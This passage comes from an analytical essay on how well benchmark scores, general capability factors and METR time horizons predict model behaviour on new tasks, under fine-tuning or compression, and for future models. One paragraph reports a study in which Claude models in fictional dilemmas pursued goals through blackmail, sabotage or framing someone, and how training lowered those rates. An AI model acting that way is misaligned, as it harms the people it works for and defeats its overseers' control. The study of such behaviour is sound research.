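The questionnaires were not very reliable either. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on sexism. Such inconsistency could explain a correlation near zero, but random errors alone wouldn't usually produce a negative one. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire partly measures how well a model has learned to reject openly prejudiced statements.

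Model size may also have contributed. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to score lower for racism but show more racial bias in their recommendations. The measured bias rose from 0.86 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 in the largest. Some small models may have looked unbiased only because they chose neighbourhoods haphazardly, since a model has to be fairly capable to match neighbourhoods to a stereotype. These results show that agreement among tests in one format is weak evidence about behaviour in another. They don't show that capability scores usually fail in this way, because the questionnaires measure attitudes and the researchers tried only one practical task for each. All the puzzle tasks in Kearns's data were multiple-choice, so the correlations among them may be partly due to their shared format.

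### How a strong correlation can hide large errors

Most of these findings are compatible with a general factor, because a strong correlation across a population of models allows large errors for individual models. Suppose scores on a standard test correlate at 0.9 with scores on a new task, and the new-task scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Forecasts based on the standard test will still have errors with a standard deviation of almost nine points (20 × √(1 − 0.9²)). The forecasts will be good enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but a few will be wrong by nearly 20 points.

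The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If scores on the standard test have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, but only two points among the similar models a customer is considering, the correlation among those similar models will be only about 0.2. The relationship between the tests hasn't changed and the forecasts are just as accurate, but the models' expected results are so close together that forecast errors mostly determine which one does best.

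*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task and comparing each run's results on two sets of questions. For the smaller BERT, the top 15% of runs on one set beat the average on the other by only 0.09 percentage points. Results on the two sets were more strongly correlated for the larger BERT, whose training was less stable and produced runs that differed more in quality. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the runs' underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger.

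The public leaderboard that Kearns used includes models with fewer than one billion parameters and others with more than 140 billion, so even a rough measure of quality will produce strong correlations between test scores. By contrast, only 1.2 points separated the best and worst of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT on the standard test. A general factor could therefore be a good reason to expect a leading model to beat a very weak one at an untested task, but a poor reason to expect one leading model to beat another.

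How well the factor predicts new results also depends on which tasks go into it. If researchers added ten more tests that can be solved by word matching, the general factor would look stronger but would be no better at predicting results on swapped sentences. Dhar and colleagues found that models' rankings on ARC-AGI, the puzzles that inspired ConceptARC, differed considerably from their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A new task may resemble the tests in the factor as closely as Kearns's two object-recall tasks resemble each other, or as little as the sports task resembles the logic puzzle.

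In Jung and colleagues' study, the problem was the relationship between the questionnaire and the task. A narrow range of models can't explain the results, because the models varied widely in size and the rankings still didn't match.

### What a general factor comes from

Whether the general factor is likely to extend to an unusual task depends on what produces the factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at many apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

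*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds a similar division among researchers. When larger models improve on many tasks, researchers who believe in a single universal intelligence see evidence that AI is approaching it, while those who think intelligence consists of many separate capacities see only improvement on particular benchmarks.

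The correlations can't settle this disagreement. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, pointed out that tests can be correlated without a single general ability if they draw on overlapping sets of smaller ones. Suppose there are 100 equally important skills, and a model's strength in one doesn't predict its strength in another. Each of 19 benchmarks depends on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks will share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 (36 ÷ 60), close to the average that Kearns found. The first principal component would capture about 62% of the variation among models, more than in Epoch AI's data, even though the example includes no general ability.

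Kearns favours a third explanation, that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the 19 tasks. In the structured model, which takes size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also assumes that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve and left size out, the figures were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with size contributing little.

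Model size explains some of the pattern, since the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns controlled for it. The remaining correlation might reflect a shared ability, but it might also reflect the amount or quality of the text a model learned from, since neither depends only on the number of parameters. Many of the models are also related. The leaderboard's models have only 64 architectures among them, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,395 independent cases, a problem Reynolds warned about.

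If the general factor comes from common training, it resembles one of Block's design properties, and it would predict performance well on tasks that most developers train for but poorly on tasks that none of them do. Epoch AI sees some evidence for this in the second component of its data. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, because they would have less need for such data if improvement in one area spread easily to others. But developers might spend the money even if improvement did spread easily.

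A better test would be to find a task unlike anything in the models' training and see whether the models with the highest general capability also do best at it. They should in the deep world, but their advantage should mostly disappear in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the models were trained on. A developer could check a candidate task by searching its own training data for similar ones.

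## Predicting the effects of interventions

Unlike a new task, an intervention changes something in the model that helped to produce its score, so the effect depends on how the model worked beforehand. Suppose engineers disable the most important component in each adder. In the carrying model, this is the step that carries digits. Only about 13% of sums of two three-digit numbers need no carry, so the model's accuracy on these sums would fall from 90% to about 12%. In the patchwork model, the most important heuristic might affect only a fifth of the sums, and accuracy would stay at 70% or more. An evaluator who had only the two scores would have no reason to expect different results.

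Some interventions change the input, such as rewording a question or adding distracting text. Others change the weights, such as fine-tuning or compressing a model. Others act on internal parts, such as switching off an attention head. These types overlap, since engineers compress some models by deleting whole layers.

### Changing the input

Changing the input is the mildest intervention because it leaves the model intact. It is also the closest to giving the model a new task, except that the right answer stays the same and the evaluator has to predict how much the change will matter.

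Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected the data on irrelevant context that Reynolds used. They tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words in front of it. Reynolds's figure of nearly seven points for the typical change on individual questions seems to include chance variation between repeated answers. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of that variation, the median change was about four points, still well above the typical change in a model's average score.

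A small average change could hide large losses on some questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's score fell by 3 points overall but by 53 points on the 10% of questions where it fell most.

Models with nearly equal scores also reacted differently to the same pseudo-words. On GPQA, adding them lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.9 points from 57.3% and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.5 points from 57.2%. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so different mechanisms are only one possible cause.

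Even within a single model, the effect of one distraction only partly predicted the effect of another. GPT-5.4 was given several kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and random tokens, and the correlation between their effects on its MMLU-Pro performance averaged 0.37. The correlation between the effects of 10 tokens and 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words was 0.08. Accuracy tended to change more on questions where a model's answers already varied, but this variation barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

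### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can raise a score while leaving in place the mechanism that engineers wanted to replace.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* with small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They added a box to 60% of the training pictures and positioned it according to what the picture showed, so a network could give the right answer from the box alone. They then fine-tuned two versions of the network on 2,500 pictures without boxes, one in the ordinary way and the other with a method they had designed to stop it from relying on the box.

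| Test pictures | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after the new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |

The two networks differ in accuracy by less than two points on pictures without a box. Moving the box to a random place ruins one network's accuracy but hardly affects the other's.

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes to the input. This defines a mechanism by how a model responds rather than by its internal parts. Similar models therefore respond alike to those changes by definition, so the classification is useful for prediction only if they also respond alike to other interventions. The researchers found some evidence of such a connection. When two networks responded differently to the boxes, a network with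 weights partway between theirs typically did worse than either.

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model gains from later training. Developers often teach reasoning in two stages, first fine-tuning a model on worked solutions and then using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to test whether a high mathematics score after the first stage predicts a high score after the second. For one set of Llama 3 models, the earlier score explained 43% of the variation in the later one. Training on more worked solutions raised a Mistral model's scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but raised a Qwen3 model's score only before it.

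Kang and colleagues found that they could predict the final score better from the share of questions a model got right at least once in many attempts. A hypothetical example shows why this might help. One model has a 30% chance of solving every question, while another always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 30%. With 16 attempts at each question, the first model will solve nearly all of them at least once, which gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reward, while the second will still solve only 30%. This measure and the model's prediction error on solutions it hadn't trained on explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation in final scores. Neither measure requires examining the mechanism, so a score supplemented with such measures can sometimes predict the effect of an intervention well.

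Other training results are harder to explain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, even though random rewards should teach a model nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo 2 models only slightly, or made them worse.

Qwen may have memorised much of the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If Qwen did memorise them, the training may have made memorised answers easier to bring out, and a model that had never seen the test would gain little. The review describes two rival explanations and leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that two saved versions of one OLMo 2 model responded differently to training on the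 same answers with the same random rewards, so the difference must have come from the versions themselves.

A similar problem arises in training for good conduct rather than capability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with more such examples. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits.

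The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about their dilemmas. This improved the test result by the same amount with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the model also did better on an audit. Two versions of Claude could therefore have nearly the same test result but behave differently elsewhere, depending on how Anthropic trained them. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice conversations worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct behaviour, but the researchers did not compare the two versions' internal mechanisms.

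### Compression

Engineers compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by storing each weight with fewer bits. They usually check the result by comparing benchmark scores before and after. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that this check can miss many changed answers. They tested six compression methods on seven tasks. Accuracy mostly stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

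Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains and losses nearly cancel out. A model's chosen answer usually has a smaller lead over the alternatives when it is wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change it. For example, one method changed 8.7% of a Llama 2 model's right answers on a general knowledge test and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which made up for the losses.

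The effect of a given method also depended heavily on the model. One 8-bit method changed 3.1% of the largest Llama 2 model's correct answers and 36.4% of Yi-34B's, although the researchers had not matched these models on accuracy. Outside the benchmarks, compressed models with many changed answers did worse in multi-turn conversations.

Later studies have found the same pattern. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Rababah and colleagues compared models with compressed versions stored at 2 to 8 bits and found that behaviour diverged at moderate compression even when accuracy looked unchanged. A firm that only needs to know how many invoices a compressed model will total correctly may be able to rely on the model's score. But if the firm expects the model to repeat answers it has already approved, it needs to compare the answers themselves.

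### Changing internal parts

The differences can be even larger when researchers alter a particular component, as when they replaced the best attention head in each of the ten Pythia runs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which testing the models on more questions would not help an evaluator predict such differences. The models are small networks that take the position of a point in a picture and output its colour. Each network produces a single picture, which shows its response to every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people evolve pictures over many generations. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull.

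The two networks had the same output at every point, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But when the researchers varied the networks' weights, the evolved network was much better at producing coherent variations of the skull. Its internal parts corresponded more closely to separate features of the picture, while the trained network had split and mixed those features.

These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues only suggest that large models may have the same problem. If so, engineers could find it hard to change one ability without affecting others. The researchers give the example of an image generator in which altering the neurons for hair colour also changes the leaves in the background.

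### Carrying an effect from one population to another

Nobody can test every intervention on every model, so engineers have to rely on experiments with other models. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call the general form of this problem transportability. Researchers have measured a causal effect by experiment in one population and want to predict it in another, where they can only observe. For example, doctors who tested a drug in a city of mostly young people might want to predict its average effect in a city with an older population. If age is the only relevant difference, they can measure the effect in each age group in the first city and average the results using the second city's age distribution.

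The same method works for the adders if the populations differ only in how many models use each mechanism. Suppose compression lowers accuracy on short sums by 2 points in models that carry and by 20 points in patchwork models. The average loss is then 3.8 points in a population where nine in ten high scorers carry (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) and 14.6 points in one where three in ten do (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20). An engineer who had compressed models only from the first population could still predict the average loss in the second, provided she had recorded the loss for each mechanism and could estimate what share of the second population's high scorers carry. She could estimate that share by testing those models on eight-digit sums, without compressing any of them.

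Reweighting by the original score would not help, because every model in both populations scores 90%. The engineer would predict a loss of 3.8 points for the second population too.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the populations might differ. They can then work out whether the effect applies to the new population and, if it does, which measurements they need from each population. If the populations differ only in their mixture of mechanisms, reweighting is enough. If the new population includes a mechanism that nobody has compressed, or if its carrying models respond differently to compression, the engineer needs a new experiment or further knowledge that connects the two cases.

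The diagram has to come from knowledge of the models, which engineers often lack. Someone who had seen only Kang and colleagues' results for the Mistral model, for example, might have expected more worked solutions to improve the Qwen3 model's final score. To predict otherwise, they would have needed to know in advance that the models differed in a relevant way. In the audit, Reynolds defers to requirements like Pearl and Bareinboim's for causal claims.

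### When the mechanism makes no difference

A functionalist can reply that some interventions have the same effect whatever the mechanism. Connecting both adders to a calculator is a trivial example, because the calculator would then do the adding. But the effect of asking each model for every sum three times and taking the majority answer could depend on the mechanism. If the carrying model's errors are random, voting would raise its accuracy on short sums from 90% to about 97%. The patchwork model might make the same mistake every time, in which case voting would not improve its accuracy.

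The functionalist's best evidence on changes to the input comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models questions from six data sets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions with the same meaning, and the researchers counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. If errors had fallen at random among the versions, they would have been consistent on between 33% and 54%.

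This is good evidence that a model will handle rewording better on tasks where its accuracy is high than on tasks where it is low. It is weaker evidence about how models with similar scores compare, because pooling very easy and very hard data sets makes a strong relationship more likely. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

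Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which accuracy and stability moved in opposite directions. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on a broad knowledge test before its final stages of training and 78.5% afterward. But adding irrelevant context shifted its results on individual questions by an average of 8.4 points after those stages, up from 6.7 before. Zhang and colleagues measured stability differently from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

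The strongest evidence on changes to the weights and internal parts comes from Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026). She studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models, made with nine kinds of alteration, including storing weights with fewer bits, deleting layers and adding random noise. For each copy, she measured how far the next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If a model's probabilities for two next tokens go from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%, the total variation is five percentage points.

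The share of positions at which the model's preferred token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An engineer who knows the total variation can therefore estimate how often the preferred token changed without knowing which kind of alteration caused the change. Felicio also tested preregistered predictions. The ratio held for all eight models on a new collection of computer code. For three further models, it stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 compressed copies, though it fell below one on code for two of the models.

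Felicio's explanation is similar to the physicists' explanation of universality. A small disturbance changes a model's preferred token only where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and most compression methods affect these near-ties much as random noise would. The number of changed tokens therefore depends mainly on the size of the disturbance and the number of near-ties.

This regularity holds across many alterations and several families of models, as a functionalist would hope. But nobody established that the models performed the tasks by different mechanisms. An engineer also has to alter a model before she can measure its total variation, so she can't use the ratio to predict from a benchmark score how much a planned compression will change. And two copies with the same number of changed preferences may differ in how much the changes matter, since most of them might replace a word with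 a synonym in one copy and digits in a sum in the other.

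## Predicting future models

Future models can't be tested yet, so forecasts about them usually extend a trend in past models' scores. These forecasts combine two predictions. The first is that later models will qualify for the label, for example that nearly all of next year's models will score at least 90% on short sums. The second is that the label will still predict the same things about the models that have it, for example that models with such scores will still average about 78.5% on eight-digit sums.

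A capability label can stop predicting what it predicted for earlier models, even as more models qualify for it, because a new training method can change the mixture of mechanisms behind the label or add one that no earlier model had. In this respect the label is like pain as Fodor described it, an open disjunction to which new realizers can always be added.

### Forecasts from a few capability dimensions

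Developers have long used scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy at predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use benchmark scores instead of size. As Kearns describes the method, they used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a few capability dimensions, then fitted a curve relating those dimensions to performance on a further task. A forecaster can fit the curve to weaker models and use it to predict how stronger ones will perform.

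This approach requires no knowledge of mechanisms, but it assumes that stronger models will follow the same curve. In Kearns's test on the puzzle tasks, it did much better than model size alone. But Kearns also argues that the main dimension is largely a stand-in for size and that the method fits the observed benchmarks too closely. If so, its forecasts should work best while developers improve models mainly by making them bigger. Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by having them reason at length before answering.

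Reynolds's figures of 92% before that change and 64% after it come from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer collected the published scores of 39 models on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. He then divided the models by release date and calculated how much of the variation in each group's scores a single component captured.

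| Release period | Models with all four scores | Share of variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer rightly calls these results preliminary. The share had already fallen from 92% to 80% before the reasoning models arrived, so those models can't explain the whole decline. The last figure comes from only four models. Even if four models' scores on four benchmarks were pure noise, the first component would capture about 60% of the variation on average, because some pattern nearly always appears by chance in so small a group.

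When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component captured 93% of the variance. Pooling raises this share because later models beat earlier ones at almost everything. After he removed each benchmark's average rise over time, the share was 81%. A 2025 model's high score on one benchmark is therefore still a good reason to expect it to beat a 2023 model on another, but such a score may be a weaker guide to differences between models released in the same year.

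Krakauer also added a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and looked at what remained of the scores after removing the general component. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, those that did unusually well at competition mathematics also did unusually well at science, with a correlation of 0.92. Among models from the next six months, the correlation was only 0.13. Models that were unusually good at school mathematics tended to be unusually weak at science in both periods, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.77. A forecaster who projected both relationships from the first period would have been right only about the one between school mathematics and science. The groups are very small, so the exact figures mean little.

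Later evidence suggests that the general factor persists. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component captured 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores on a set of economic benchmarks. But tests of the benchmarks' structure disagreed with tests of what they predict, so a strong first component doesn't guarantee that the scores will predict anything outside that set.

### METR's time horizons

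Percentage scores are awkward for long-range forecasts because they can't rise above 100%. The curve that best fitted the record scores on Krakauer's programming benchmark levelled off at 104%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this limit by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. For example, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that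 took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

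The exponential trend has thus continued, though some people who study it closely still underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher withdrew a forecast for the end of 2026 as too low. The researcher no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by then, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November the models had passed 24 hours but not yet reached 100.

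Estimates of the pace also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Over a year, task length would grow tenfold at the first rate and seventeenfold at the second.

Other choices affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled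 people, which could distort the doubling time itself.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that models are improving steadily in any other sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty levelled off again over some range of longer tasks, the horizon could rise sharply without any unusual advance in the models.

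The pace of improvement can change too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have predicted scores that were too low. They would have been wrong about when models would earn a label, but the label might still predict the same other things once models earned it.

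### From software to other work

It is harder to establish whether a time horizon predicts the same things for later models. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

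The November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar gap when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

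These results show that a long horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment, but they don't show that the relationship between the two has changed. Models may have been worse at judgment all along. To find out, someone would have to give the same judgment tasks to older models and check whether a given gain in time horizon used to bring a larger gain in judgment than it does now.

### Two tests of research judgment

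Even the first kind of trend can be difficult to establish for research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

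Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and scored lower, but the test is too small to show that models' judgment is getting worse. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so any score within about ten points of chance is compatible with guessing. If 20 models picked proposals at random, the best of them would score about 60% on average. A model whose true rate of agreement with researchers was 55% would still get half or fewer of the pairs right about one time in five. The same proposal can also appear in up to ten pairs, so the test provides less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

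There is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 has some relevant ability. On 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, it scored 69%, more than three standard deviations above chance if the pairs were independent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each answers it. A commenter on *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had shown their full ability, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web.

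A different test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), suggests rapid progress. It measures how efficiently models plan experiments. The tested model designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Across eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

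By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Sherburn measured the models' final results in the same experiments, he found a constant doubling time of 14.6 months. "Research taste" therefore covers at least two skills, choosing between proposals and planning experiments, and success at planning experiments might not predict success at choosing between proposals.

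### Why forecasts break

Suppose an evaluator has a rule that predicts accuracy on longer sums from scores on short ones. The rule works for several years and then fails for the newest models. These models may use a new mechanism, the short-sum test may no longer distinguish between them, or developers may have trained them to do well on it.

The explanation closest to Kim's argument is that the new models use a new mechanism. If so, their scores on short sums are genuine, and they would do just as well on freshly written short sums or on short sums inside word problems. But two models with equal scores, one from before the change and one from after it, would differ on longer sums, and their errors might follow different patterns. The evaluator could confirm the explanation by intervening on the models, for example by disabling the step that carries digits in older models and checking whether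 disabling any part of the new models has the same effect.

A test can also stop being useful when the mechanism hasn't changed. Suppose two models add column by column, and one gets 99% of short sums right and the other 99.8%. On a 100-question test, both will usually get 99 or 100 right. But by the column law, their expected accuracy on twenty-digit sums is about 94% and 99%. The evaluator can recognize this problem because the scores bunch near the ceiling. Krakauer measures how well a benchmark distinguishes models by the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, and calls the benchmark saturated when this approaches zero. A harder or much longer test of addition should separate the models again and restore the old relationship with twenty-digit sums if saturation caused the problem, but not if a new mechanism did.

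Saturation could explain part of Krakauer's result. Several of his benchmarks were close to their ceilings by the time the reasoning models were released, so the differences between those models' scores may have been mostly noise. A test can also fail to distinguish between models because it has too few questions, as TASTE does, or because it is too hard for all of them.

Training aimed at the test raises the score more than it raises the ability that people want the score to measure. If a developer trains a model on the test questions themselves and it remembers the answers, its score should fall on new questions of the same kind. If the developer trains it on thousands of similar questions instead, the model would do well on new questions in the usual format but worse on the same problems in an unfamiliar format. It also helps to compare models that finished training before and after the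 test became public, or to use a private test. Sherburn has not released the TasteVal tasks for this reason.

The direction of a forecast's error is another clue to its cause. When a test has a ceiling, models can keep improving after their scores stop rising, so forecasts based on the scores tend to be too low. Training aimed at the test tends to make forecasts too high. A new mechanism could cause an error in either direction.

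The explanations can also be true together. Training on many short sums might produce a patchwork mechanism, which would be both a new realizer and a result of training aimed at the test. The same could be happening on a larger scale with tasks that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. If improvement doesn't spread much beyond the tasks developers train on, as in what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, developers have to pay separately for progress on each benchmark. Scores could then rise on every benchmark while funding continued, with little change in performance on untrained tasks.

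### Which models to hold out

A forecaster can test a rule before relying on it by fitting it to some models and checking its predictions for the rest. Reynolds argues that a replication should vary whatever the claim is meant to extend across. To test a claim about later models, the forecaster therefore has to check the rule on models later than those she fitted it to, and to test a claim about all developers, she has to include developers whose models she didn't use for fitting.

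Holding out models at random isn't enough to test the rule. Suppose five developers have released the same number of models, all with equal scores on short sums. Four developers' models carry and get 85% of eight-digit sums right, while the fifth's use a patchwork and get 20%. With a random holdout, all five developers appear in both groups. The rule predicts an average of about 72%, which matches the held-out models' average, so it looks sound. If the forecaster instead holds out all of the fifth developer's models, the rule predicts 85% for models that score 20%.

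Holding out the best models isn't enough either. Kearns predicted the top-scoring fifth of models from weaker ones, which is closer to predicting the future than a random split is. But a high-scoring model may be older than some of the models used to fit the rule, or come from the same family as many of them. To imitate a forecast, a researcher would have to choose a date, fit the rule using only models released before it, commit to her predictions, and test them on every later model she can, including the ones that do badly.

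Even a holdout of later models can be too easy a test if nothing important has changed. For example, a rule fitted to models from 2023 might predict models from early 2024 well because developers were still training them in much the same way. A better test would fit the rule to models released before September 2024 and use it to predict later reasoning models, preferably from a developer whose earlier models were not used in the fitting. If the rule predicted those models well, that would be some evidence that it can still work after developers change how they build models.

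Forecasters would still have few independent tests of this kind. Krakauer's 39 models come mainly from six developers, and a major change in training may happen only once in several years. Reynolds recommends stating the limits of each result instead of giving one overall verdict. A forecaster might therefore report that her rule is well supported for a particular developer's next model trained in the same way, has passed one test on another developer's models, and remains untested for models built by a new method.
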